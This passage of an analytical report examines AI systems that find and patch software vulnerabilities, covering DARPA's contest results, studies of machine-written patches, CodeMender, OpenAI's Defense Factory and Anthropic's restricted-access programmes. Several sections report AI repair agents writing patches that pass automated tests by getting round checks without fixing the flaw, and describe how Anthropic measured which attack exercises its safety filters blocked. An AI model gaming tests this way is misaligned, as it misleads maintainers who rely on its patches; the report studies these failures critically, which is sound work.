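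Trail of Bits gave models a narrower role. Its engineers broke the work into fixed steps and used a model only where conventional tools fell short. Models wrote inputs to help the fuzzer reach new code and tried to trigger flaws directly. For patching, separate agents found the cause of the crash, wrote the fix, and studied failed attempts. The team avoided expensive reasoning models because it believed cheaper ones were good enough for small, well-defined tasks.

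Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, relied on models the most. Its system, RoboDuck, worked from a list of suspected bugs. Models and a static analysis tool suggested candidates, and other model agents filtered them, tried to prove they were real and wrote patches. RoboDuck sometimes submitted a patch for a flaw it had failed to trigger. This can fix a bug that is easy to recognise but hard to reach, but it risks changing code that had no flaw.

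The proof, patch and bundle columns in this table show scores before the penalty for errors. The scores come from Carney, and the spending figures come from Zhang and colleagues.

| | Proofs | Patches | Bundles | Correct submissions | Final score | Spent on computing | Spent on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 136.4 | 91% | 392.8 | $73,900 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 65.3 | 89% | 219.4 | $18,500 | $21,100 |
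| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 53.6 | 44% | 210.7 | $20,300 | $11,500 |

The teams' spending doesn't closely match their design philosophies. Trail of Bits spent more on models than on computing, while Theori did the reverse. Two lower-placed teams are easier to compare. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug used models only in supporting roles, such as writing inputs for its fuzzers, and had the second-highest score for proofs. FuzzingBrain added almost nothing but language models to its basic fuzzers, yet proved several flaws that an ordinary fuzzer couldn't find.

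To measure what the models added, Zhang and colleagues later ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the same challenges for up to six hours at a time. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The contest systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzer missed. Some required an input in a strict format, such as a PDF file with an embedded form. Others were in code that first decompressed or decoded the input, a step that randomly altered files rarely get through. The models could read the code and write a script that produced an input of the right form. But they failed on two flaws in the download tool curl because they kept getting the exact cryptographic calculations wrong.

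### Why the scores say little about the best design

Team Atlanta won by a wide margin mainly because its system, Atlantis, kept running. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth, while Atlantis kept scoring to the end. The system from 42-b3yond-6ug found many flaws but earned only 14 points for patches because the code that submitted them had a bug.

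Theori was about seven points ahead of Trail of Bits before penalties, but it lost 16 points for errors and finished third, behind Trail of Bits.

The systems also lost points because of ordinary engineering problems. The network analyser Wireshark compiled into 47 test programs of about 455 megabytes each, which filled disks or memory. One flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each proof once discarded valid proofs. In the Java library PDFBox, an easily triggered bug kept halting the search before it could reach two deeper ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

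The contest also included a small triage test. The organisers sent out 13 static analysis warnings, five of them false. The two teams that let a language model judge all 13 got ten and nine right. Trail of Bits accepted a warning only when it matched a crash its system had already produced. It made no mistakes but could judge only one of the 13, because the absence of a crash doesn't prove that a warning is false. Thirteen warnings are too few to rank the methods, but the results give little reason to trust a model's judgement of a bug report without supporting evidence.

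### Wrong patches that passed the tests

Zhang and colleagues tested how often patches that pass automated checks are still wrong. They used two simple patching agents, Claude Code and a small agent built for security repairs, both running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The agents received a working proof of each planted flaw and only had to write the fix. Automated checks then rebuilt the program, reran the proof and ran functional tests, and two people reviewed the patches that passed.

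The reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 passing patches from Claude Code and 26 of the 57 from the other agent. Some patches stopped an infinite loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting the mistake that made it endless. One fixed a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Another stopped an archive from writing files outside its folder, but did so by changing links inside the archive that should have stayed as they were.

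The contest systems mostly did better than these simple agents. The organisers counted 84% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79% of Trail of Bits' as correct, but only 32% of Theori's. Theori's score was low partly because it submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges, and the rules also marked redundant patches as inaccurate. The finalist Shellphish, whose system fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes before submitting the patch, scored 100%, though on just 11 patches. *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisers also checked submitted patches by hand after the contest, so the count of 43 successful repairs doesn't depend on automated tests alone.

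### Planted flaws and real ones

The contest systems found 86% of the planted flaws, but that rate doesn't apply to real software. An ordinary fuzzer could find more than half of the planted flaws, while most flaws left in projects that OSS-Fuzz has covered for years are ones that fuzzers miss. The systems found 22 of the 29 planted flaws that the fuzzer missed, or 76%, which is a fairer estimate but probably still too high.

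One reason is that the contest narrowed the search. Every planted flaw was reachable through a fuzz target that the organisers supplied, whereas real projects often have code that no target reaches. Of those 22 flaws, 15 were in delta scans, where a system could confine its search for planted flaws to a recent change. The changes with planted flaws were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while those without ranged from about 3,200 lines to more than a million. A few flaws were also artificial backdoors marked with the word "flag", which a system could fix by deleting them.

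Still, planted flaws allow a comparison that real ones don't, because every system faced the same known set. Zhang and colleagues could see which flaws each system missed and often work out why. Automated systems in the contest could also go from code to a tested patch in under an hour, using models that are now far behind the frontier. The contest didn't test whether the real projects would have accepted those patches, since no maintainer had to review or release a fix for a planted flaw.

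### After the contest

DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day it announced the results. According to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the published systems depended on the contest's cloud infrastructure, which no longer exists, and were "largely unusable outside their original teams". The researchers, most of them at Georgia Tech, built a framework that runs parts of these systems on a user's own machines. They moved Atlantis to the framework first and used it to find ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight open-source projects.

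DARPA and its partner agency for health research also offered $1.4 million for using the systems on real software that matters to critical infrastructure. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, by the programme's end in March 2026 the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 open-source and commercial projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data-storage tool Redis. They earned $830,000, an average of $10,000 per vulnerability. Finding these vulnerabilities is a much better sign of practical value than finding the planted flaws, but Cybersecurity Dive does not report how many of the 83 the maintainers have fixed.

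Some maintainers had already fixed the real flaws found in the final by the time the reports arrived. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which advised the organisers, thinks this was probably because the projects received new fuzz targets from the contest before the reports had been fully triaged, and fuzzers using those targets found the same bugs. OpenSSF recommends that cyber reasoning systems check a project's documentation to see what it accepts as a security bug before reporting one. This seems especially relevant to out-of-memory crashes, which some projects treat as ordinary bugs.

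For this work, the teams had to change their systems to write reports for people instead of a scoring program and to handle a wider range of inputs. Trail of Bits built a new system to analyse the software inside medical devices, which is often available only in compiled form. One of the company's engineers says that project, with the US health department, has fixed many vulnerabilities.

Operators of other infrastructure have been slower to adopt the technology. Theori, which now sells its system as Xint, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure organisations. Some potential users didn't see how the system would work in their environment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission to use it.

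When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Theori's Tyler Nighswander said his team had been living in that world "for a while now". Former contestants argue that their tools are about as effective as the AI companies' products and much cheaper to run. They have an interest in saying so, and the contest can't settle the question because it ended before Mythos Preview appeared. The published systems are available to everyone, including attackers, and users can connect them to newer models.

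Trail of Bits has since assigned its entire security research organisation to OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, where its engineers check the models' findings before maintainers see them. In the first week, they worked with 19 open-source projects and reported 51 issues, 19 of which already had fixes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*.

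## How AI systems write and check patches

After DARPA's contest, human reviewers rejected many machine-written patches that had passed every automated check. Premise 2 depends on patches that maintainers can merge and rely on, so someone must be able to tell a correct patch from one that only looks correct.

### What a correct patch does

Besides removing the root cause without breaking the program, a correct patch has to fit the project it goes into. The invented image library shows how a patch can fall short. In simplified C, the faulty code looks like this:

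```c
uint32_t size = width * height;      /* can wrap round */
uint8_t *pixels = malloc(size);      /* reserves too little memory */
memcpy(pixels, data, data_length);   /* crashes here */
```

The proof of vulnerability is the file from earlier, which claims to be 65,536 pixels wide and 65,537 high and supplies 70,000 bytes of picture data. The crash happens on the last line, where the library copies those 70,000 bytes into a space of 65,536. An agent that looks only at the crash might add a check after the first line:

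```c
if (data_length > size) return ERR_BAD_FILE;
```

The library now rejects the file, and its old tests still pass because they use ordinary pictures. But the multiplication still wraps round. If the library accepts incomplete pictures, an attacker can cut the picture data to 60,000 bytes and the file will load. The library then treats the picture as 65,537 rows high but has memory for exactly one row. If the user inverts the colours, the library processes the picture row by row and writes outside that memory when it reaches the second row.

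A better patch checks the dimensions before multiplying them:

```c
if (height != 0 && width > UINT32_MAX / height) return ERR_TOO_LARGE;
```

This removes the cause, and every picture that loaded correctly before still does. Whether the patch fits the project depends on the project's conventions. If the library already has a function for safe multiplication, for example, the maintainer will want the patch to use it. A patch that shut the program down instead of returning an error would also stop the attack, but it would shut down the whole messaging app.

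*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a real patch with a similar problem. In the programming language PHP, the function `range()` lists the values between two ends. The call `range(9.9, '0')`, which mixes a number with text, crashed because a faulty check sent it to code meant only for text. A repair agent stopped the crash by adding a rule that both ends must be text, and PHP's existing tests passed. But PHP is supposed to accept the mixture and count down from 9.9 to 0.9, as it does with the developers' own patch.

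### How often a passing patch is wrong

When PHP's developers fixed the bug, they also added a test for the expected list, and the agent's patch failed it. Yu and colleagues used tests like this to measure how often the usual checks approve a bad patch. They collected 209 known vulnerabilities from 20 open-source projects, each with the test the developers wrote for the official fix. Three repair systems, each running GPT-4.1 and then Claude Sonnet 4, both models from 2025, made five attempts at every flaw. The systems produced 2,952 patches that stopped the original proof and passed the project's existing tests. The researchers then ran the developers' newer tests on these patches and manually compared each one that passed to the official fix.

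| What further checking showed | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the developers' new tests | 1,250 | 42% |
| Passed, but got round a check instead of fixing the flaw | 172 | 6% |
| Correct, but slower than the official patch | 56 | 2% |
| Correct, but clumsier than the official patch | 208 | 7% |
| Equivalent to the official patch | 1,266 | 43% |

So nearly half of the patches that ordinary automated checks would have approved were wrong by this standard. The standard may be slightly too strict. Some of the new tests compare the program's exact output, so a safe patch could fail because it worded an error message differently.

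For 28% of the flaws, every patch that passed the older checks was wrong, even though the systems had up to 30 attempts at each flaw. They were particularly unreliable on flaws with a standard remedy, such as missing null pointer checks. Yu and colleagues suspect that the models added the routine check without looking for the underlying mistake.

Newer models still make many of these errors. In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published a study of 6,080 patches written by frontier models. According to noze's *Model-generated patches*, a summary of the study, only 26.0% fixed the flaw without changing the program's behaviour. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed the behaviour, and 53.9% left the flaw in place or added a new one. But these averages come from few flaws. 1Password generated 540 patches for each pairing of a flaw with a model and dropped a total of 400 that the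 models had flagged, which works out to only twelve pairings. It also chose complex flaws and revised the report in November, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the general result.

People write incomplete fixes too. Li and Paxson (2017), cited by Lbath and colleagues, reported that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability fully. That rate isn't directly comparable with the failure rates above, because it covers fixes that projects had already adopted, while Yu and colleagues and 1Password judged patches that no maintainer had yet seen. But it is a reasonable target for machine-written patches that have been through review.

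### CodeMender

Google DeepMind's CodeMender, an agent built on the company's Gemini models, is designed to catch bad patches before a maintainer sees them. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes how the agent first uses a debugger and a code browser to trace a vulnerability to its cause. In one case, the crash report pointed to a buffer overflow, but the mistake was in how the program kept track of XML elements while reading a file. The final patch changed only a few lines, none of them where the program had crashed.

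The agent then writes a patch and checks it with several tools. Regression tests check whether existing features still work. Differential testing runs the old and new versions of the program on the same input and compares their behaviour. CodeMender can also fuzz the program or use an SMT solver, a tool that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. For the image library, a solver could look for dimensions that pass a new size check but whose calculated size still wraps round, such as the 32,768 by 131,073 image that got past the flawed width limit.

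A critic model then checks the patched code against the original for unintended changes in behaviour. If it finds any, the agent revises the patch. As of October 2025, Google's researchers were reviewing every patch that passed this check before submitting it to an open-source project.

After six months of CodeMender's development, projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes, including some in codebases as large as 4.5 million lines. Acceptance is better evidence than passing a test suite, because maintainers know what their program is supposed to do. But Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches Google submitted, or how many its reviewers rejected beforehand. The 72 fixes show that the system can write acceptable patches, but not how often it does.

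Lbath and colleagues say AI systems began patching real software unaided that month, four months after they began finding vulnerabilities unaided. Besides CodeMender, they cite an agent whose fix was accepted into the networking library Netty, and PortGPT, which adapts existing security fixes to older versions of the Linux kernel. Maintainers merged all the kernel patches that PortGPT's developers submitted. However, PortGPT's task is easier than CodeMender's, because somebody has already worked out the right fix.

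### Automatic patches for OSS-Fuzz projects

In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service. When a fuzzer finds a memory error in a C or C++ project, OSS-Fuzz now sends the crash details and the source code to CodeMender, which investigates several possible causes in parallel and writes a patch. OSS-Fuzz then compiles the patched program in an isolated environment, reruns the input that caused the crash and runs the functional tests. If the patch passes these checks, the maintainer receives a bug report with the patch attached.

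*From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) presents this as a way to reduce maintainers' work and says that many projects have received AI-generated patches that took more time to review than they saved. Google therefore sends no patches to projects that restrict AI-written code, and any other project can opt out.

Every case therefore starts with an input that crashes the program. But many wrong patches in Yu and colleagues' experiment passed when that kind of input and the existing tests were rerun. CodeMender's own analysis should catch some wrong patches, and Google's engineers also review each proposed patch, though Google describes this review as temporary. Kilian and Ingram don't say how many patches the service had sent or how many of those maintainers had merged, so outsiders can't judge from their announcement whether the automated checks would be good enough alone.

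### OpenAI's Defense Factory

Defense Factory is OpenAI's name for a system that continuously finds and fixes vulnerabilities in an organisation's own software. OpenAI described it in September 2026, after using it on its own systems. It grew out of an emergency effort in which more than 250 people worked across more than 100 service areas.

According to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, agents first list the company's systems and who is responsible for each. They then scan the code for possible flaws and try to reproduce each one in an isolated copy of the running service. The agents identified 37% of the findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% in a running system. After that test, the false-positive rate was 0.81%.

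Each confirmed flaw then goes to the team that owns the affected service. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote all the patches. The agents test each patch against the running service to see whether it stops the attack and whether the service still works normally. People review important changes before they go live. OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, though some teams had started on urgent problems before the full system was ready.

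The company also found that a merged patch wasn't always running on all its machines, so it began retesting fixes after deployment. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a guide for other organisations, recommends the same step. It also gives the example of Ramp, a financial technology company, where agents fixed about 100 issues in six days and people reviewed the changes.

OpenAI rolled back only 0.53% of the fixes. Lbath and colleagues rely on this figure when they credit the Defense Factory with expert-level patching. The figure is encouraging, but it mostly measures how often fixes caused visible trouble, such as a payment page that stops loading, because that is usually why engineers roll back a change. A patch can leave the flaw in place without causing any such trouble. The bad patch that compares `data_length` with `size` in the image library would probably never be rolled back, because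 ordinary users would never notice anything wrong.

An independent reviewer can look for this sort of mistake, even if the service seems to be running well, by tracing the cause, trying a variation on the original attack and reading the surrounding code. The Defense Factory's retests are closer to such a review than its rollback rate is, but OpenAI hasn't published how many fixes failed the retests. It also hasn't said how many fixes it made, how long it watched them or what it counted as a rollback. A rate of 0.53% could mean one rollback among 188 fixes in a week, or 50 among 9,400 over several months.

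Even a complete record from OpenAI might not apply to open-source projects. The company can run its agents on full copies of its services and ask the engineers who built them about unexpected behaviour. An outsider who sends a patch to a volunteer usually can't do either. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, open-source maintainers merged 69% of the patches, according to Lbath and colleagues. People outside OpenAI, which supplied the model, made these decisions. However, maintainers can reject a sound patch for other reasons, so the remaining 31% weren't necessarily wrong.

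### Benchmarks and model judges

Benchmarks make it easier to compare how well models write patches. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 public vulnerabilities in software written in Python, JavaScript and Go, languages that most earlier benchmarks had neglected. For 230 of these vulnerabilities, an isolated environment runs an exploit and the program's functional tests against each proposed patch. In some trials the model received the faulty function, and in others it had to find the fault itself.

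In November 2025 the best system repaired 53 of the 230 flaws, or 23%. Ninety-eight of the flaws were repaired by at least one system, but only five by every model. Most of the successful patches were simple.

By July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, could repair 80% of the flaws in a revised version of the benchmark, compared with 81% to 84% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lbath and colleagues. The revision changed the tests, so the rise from 23% doesn't measure how much the models improved. But the small gap between the newer models suggests that an organisation without access to the best closed models can write patches almost as well.

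These flaws and their official fixes were public by 2025, so a volunteer maintainer with a newly discovered flaw can't count on the same success rate. Lbath and colleagues only infer that open-weight models can patch real software unaided, partly because PortGPT also works with them.

If models could check patches reliably, maintainers would have much less to review. Wei and colleagues found that model judges missed syntax errors and approved patches that merely resembled the official fix. In a later benchmark that Lbath and colleagues cite, a model judge agreed with a careful human reader in 85% of cases.

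If a judge with 85% accuracy checked 200 patches, half of them wrong, and erred equally often on good and bad ones, it would approve 85 correct patches and 15 wrong ones. It would reject the other 100, including 15 correct ones. The maintainer would have half as many patches to read, and the share of wrong ones would fall from 50% to 15%. The judge would be useful as a filter, but it would approve too many wrong patches for them to be merged without human review.

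*EviRepair* (2026) describes a system in which one group of agents diagnoses the flaw, a separate reviewer agent checks the evidence for the diagnosis, and other agents write the patch only after that check. On average, the system resolved 16% more flaws than comparable systems on PatchEval and 40% more on SEC-bench, a benchmark of C and C++ flaws. The extra model calls make it slower and more expensive, and the paper cautions that passing a benchmark doesn't guarantee that a patch has removed the flaw or left the rest of the program intact.

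### Removing many flaws at once

A patch fixes only a known flaw, but CodeMender can also rewrite existing code so that attackers can no longer exploit a whole class of mistakes. Google used it on parts of libwebp, a widely used image library that attackers had exploited to break into iPhones without the owner doing anything. CodeMender added annotations that tell the compiler how much memory each pointer may use. The compiler then inserts a check wherever the program might read or write beyond that limit.

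In the invented library, such an annotation would mark `pixels` as having room for `size` bytes. The program would then stop when it tried to invert the second row of the malicious picture, even if nobody had corrected the multiplication. The attacker could still crash the program but couldn't use the stray write to take control of it. Popa and Flynn say that annotations would have made the earlier libwebp flaw, and most other buffer overflows in the annotated parts of that library, impossible to exploit.

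Memory-safe languages such as Rust have this protection built in. Memory errors made up 76% of the vulnerabilities in the Android platform in 2019 and less than 20% in 2025, according to Google figures cited by Lbath and colleagues. A rise in other flaws would also lower that share, but a fall this large over six years is hard to explain that way alone. Lbath and colleagues assessed 15 defences and rated the evidence as strong only for memory-safe languages.

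The evidence concerns new code, however, and writing new features in Rust does not fix bugs in existing C code. Automated translation could help, but Lbath and colleagues report that language models have so far translated only programs and libraries of a few thousand lines at most from C into safe Rust. By comparison, Yu and colleagues count about 109,000 lines in the image library libtiff and about 1.4 million in PHP.

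When nobody needs a piece of code, deleting it is simpler than patching it and removes every flaw in it, including those that no search has found. In experiments published in 2013, researchers removed unneeded parts of the Linux kernel and cut its attack surface, the code an attacker can reach, by 50% to 85%. More recently, Anthropic used Claude to remove a fifth of the OpenSSH code that a stranger can reach before logging in. OpenSSH is a standard program for controlling computers remotely, so a flaw in that part of the code would be especially valuable to an attacker. But someone has to know which features are unused, and a feature that one organisation never needs may be essential to another.

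A machine-checked mathematical proof can offer a stronger guarantee than fuzzing, because it covers every input within stated limits. In October 2026 Anthropic reported proofs that 239 entry points in 123 libraries couldn't crash on inputs up to a fixed size. A small limit would be enough to find the flaw in the image library, because the product of dimensions of 65,536 by 65,536 wraps round to zero, which leaves no room for even one byte of picture data. The same limit might miss the old FFmpeg flaw, which needs a video frame with more than 65,000 slices.

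These proofs also don't cover flaws that cause no crash. To rule those out, someone has to specify precisely what the program should do. In a benchmark that Lbath and colleagues cite, models did poorly when they had to produce the code, its specification and the proof together. Earlier formally verified systems failed mostly where the proven code interacted with unproven code.

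## Vendors scanning their own code with restricted models

A company that scans its own code can take each finding to the engineers who wrote the code, and they can test and release the fix. Project Glasswing began mostly with organisations in this position. They are the easiest case for premise 2, the claim that maintainers and vendors fix the findings correctly. If paid engineers can't keep up with the flaws in their own products, volunteer maintainers have little chance of keeping up with the flaws in theirs.

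### The terms of Project Glasswing

The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic expected them to use Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities, test compiled programs and simulate attacks on their own systems. The 40 or so other organisations could scan open-source software as well as their own.

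Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After the trial period, they would pay $25 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. The search of OpenBSD described earlier cost less than $20,000, so the full $100 million would pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size.

Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source organisations: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Cash can pay people to check reports and write fixes, but Anthropic gave 25 times as much in credit as in cash. This imbalance affected Microsoft and Apple, which already have security staff, less than volunteers.

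The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* described OpenAI as the most conspicuous absentee and cited reports that it was about six months behind. OpenAI could search its code with its own models, an alternative other organisations lacked. All eleven launch partners are American, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that the first group had too few members from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware.

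On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in those industries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Many maintain software that other organisations depend on. This is a sensible way to choose, because a hospital doesn't need the model itself if the makers of its equipment use it well. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

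Even so, the programme had only about 200 members, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities. Europe got access to Mythos only after a standoff, according to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

### Results without direct access to the model

Anyone who can give a model whatever instructions they like can try to use it to attack someone else's machine instead of finding flaws. In August, Anthropic therefore began to offer some customers the model's findings without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code, now used Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic was also working with security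 companies to build Mythos 5 into their products. It had already released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with filters that blocked security work useful to both attackers and defenders.

If a customer's code contained the image library's overflow, Claude Security would report the flaw's type and severity, the model's confidence level, and a suggested fix. The customer couldn't then ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit. The customer's engineers would develop the fix further with whichever ordinary Claude models they already had, and a person would have to approve the patch.

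A list of findings about somebody else's software can still help an attacker. Anthropic intends the scans for code that the customer owns, but doesn't explain how it checks ownership. Ownership could be hard to verify for open-source code, which anyone can copy into their own repository.

Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. TNW pointed out that credits only help projects that already have people to use them.

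On 6 October Anthropic combined Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams less restricted versions of its other models. The combined programme has the three tiers mentioned earlier:

- Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents, analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can qualify.
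- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Only organisations can apply.
- Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions and is for testing systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews applicants together with the US government, and existing Glasswing members move to this tier.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how Anthropic tested what the first two tiers permit. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten attack exercises, with five attempts at each. Without special access, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they interrupted 46, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they interrupted none, and the model completed 34. The model's ability to carry out attacks therefore depended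 heavily on its filters, but the exercises didn't measure how well Anthropic can tell an honest applicant from a dishonest one.

OpenAI also has a vetted access programme for security teams, and according to TNW, both companies' programmes follow the same logic. OpenAI's Daybreak initiative also includes Patch the Planet. Both companies check the identity of people who want fewer restrictions, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether such checks reduce misuse and rated the evidence for access controls as weak.

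### What the partners reported after a month

Anthropic had promised to report publicly within 90 days, and its May update met that deadline. The figures below come from that update, which was partly based on what partners and outside testers had told Anthropic.

| Organisation | Reported result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 partners together | More than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities | Findings |
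| Cloudflare | 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity | Findings |
| Mozilla | 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 | Fixes |
| Palo Alto Networks | More than five times as many patches as usual in its latest release | Patches released |
| Microsoft | Larger patch releases "for some time" | A forecast |
| Oracle | Finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before | Speed, without a figure |

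The 10,000 serious flaws average about 200 per partner, which fits Anthropic's statement that most partners had each found hundreds. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. But Anthropic didn't say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed, or who had judged their severity.

In Anthropic's separate scan of open-source projects, only 62.4% of the findings that reviewers assessed were as serious as the model had rated them. If the partners' total of 10,000 relied on the model's ratings, and those ratings overstated severity at the same rate, about 6,200 of the flaws would be serious. The reviewers didn't check the partners' findings, so their work can't confirm the total.

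Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, used the model to scan the systems its service most depends on. It found 2,000 bugs, a fifth of them serious, so the total makes the result look more alarming than it was. Cloudflare's security team considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic did not report that rate or how many of the bugs Cloudflare had fixed.

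Mozilla's figure is more informative because it counts repairs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities while testing Mythos Preview. This was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6, so it found at most 27 with the earlier model.

The comparison suggests that the newer model found much more, since Mozilla had already searched the browser with the older one. But it isn't a controlled experiment. Mozilla's engineers had more practice by the second search, and Anthropic doesn't say how much computing or staff time went into each.

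Some evidence also comes from outside Anthropic. Lbath and colleagues cite reports from Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft, and conclude that all three shipped fixes for their own code at many times their earlier rate. For Microsoft, they compared security release documents from October 2025 and October 2026. They rate the evidence for scanning one's own code as moderate because it measures how many fixes were shipped, not how many vulnerabilities remain.

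### Why owners can fix faster

Suppose a messaging company wrote its own image loader and made the same multiplication mistake as the volunteer in the earlier example. A scan finds the overflow, and the engineer responsible for the loader opens the malicious file and sees the crash. She knows which pictures the app has to accept, so she can write the correct check herself. A colleague reviews it, and the company tests it and puts it in the next update.

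When an outsider finds the same flaw in the volunteer's library, the fix is the same single line of code, but the outsider has to write a report that a stranger can follow and then wait for the volunteer to have time. After the volunteer releases the new version, every company that uses the library has to notice the update and put it into its own product.

Anthropic gives a similar explanation for a difference in its own figures. Customers used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic launched it. Open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by then. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 2,100 includes flaws of any severity and Anthropic doesn't say how many others customers found but didn't patch.

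These customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already generally available, so vendors could get much of the benefit of scanning their own code without a place in Glasswing. The restricted model was worth the trouble only for flaws that a public model would miss or take much longer to find. Mozilla's results suggest that Firefox had many of these.

Vendors with paid staff can still be slow to fix flaws reported by outsiders. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors, gives them 120 days to produce a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Chrome's team was faster, with a median of 36 to 45 days for outside reports in 2026, and 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder.

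A vendor's control over whether its patches get installed depends on the product. Cloudflare can replace the code on its own servers, and Firefox normally updates itself. Many customers of Oracle and Palo Alto Networks have to plan an installation, test the new version and sometimes interrupt their work. A release with five times as many patches takes them more effort to install.

Keeping the whole process inside one company also removes some of the pressure to fix flaws. An outside finder who follows coordinated disclosure will eventually publish, which gives the vendor a reason to fix the flaw. A company that finds its own flaw has no deadline set by anyone else, so it can postpone an awkward repair for a year, and its customers may never learn that the flaw existed.

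### The rise in vendors' CVE records

Public CVE records can be used to check these accounts independently of Anthropic's statements. From January to October 2026, issuers published 89,749 records, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

Lbath and colleagues divided the records by who had issued them. Vendors and open-source projects can issue records for their own software, and third parties such as bug bounty programmes can issue them for software made by others.

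| Issuer | Records in 2026 compared with 2025 | Earlier growth |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors and projects, for their own software | 2.8 times as many | At most 1.3 times a year from 2019 to 2025 |
| Third parties | 1.6 times as many | Faster than vendors' since 2022 |

Vendors' records had been growing more slowly, then suddenly grew much faster. Vendors had always had access to their own code, so Lbath and colleagues take this reversal as a sign that code owners have gained the most from AI discovery so far. Six issuers account for two thirds of the total increase: Oracle, Microsoft, GitHub, the security company VulnCheck, the Linux kernel and Chrome. The presence of Oracle and Microsoft fits what Anthropic reported about them in May.

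However, the organisation that issues a record isn't always the one that found the flaw. If an independent researcher reports a bug in Chrome, Google can issue the record, which then counts as Google's own. The number of outside finders may also have risen. Among the 43% of 2026 records that credit anyone, Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier. Most of the credits went to people or organisations that had never received one before. Some of the increase in vendors' records probably comes from these newcomers rather than from vendors' own scans.

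Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 name an AI system as the finder. The real share is almost certainly higher, by an unknown amount, because most records don't mention any tool. The timing fits the spread of AI scanning, and the difference between 2.8 and 1.6 is large enough to take seriously, but the records can't show how much of the increase came from restricted models or from AI in general.

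### The October survey

In October Anthropic published a much larger figure. Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source projects had found about 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated critical or high, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

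The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of partners about their own systems. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, an Italian news report, says that only 33 organisations supplied data, so each found about 3,900 on average. Anthropic expected the true number to be at least five times as high. That estimate would be plausible if the roughly 170 other members had found nearly as many each. But the organisations that used the model most may also have been the most likely to respond, in which case multiplying by five would overstate the total.

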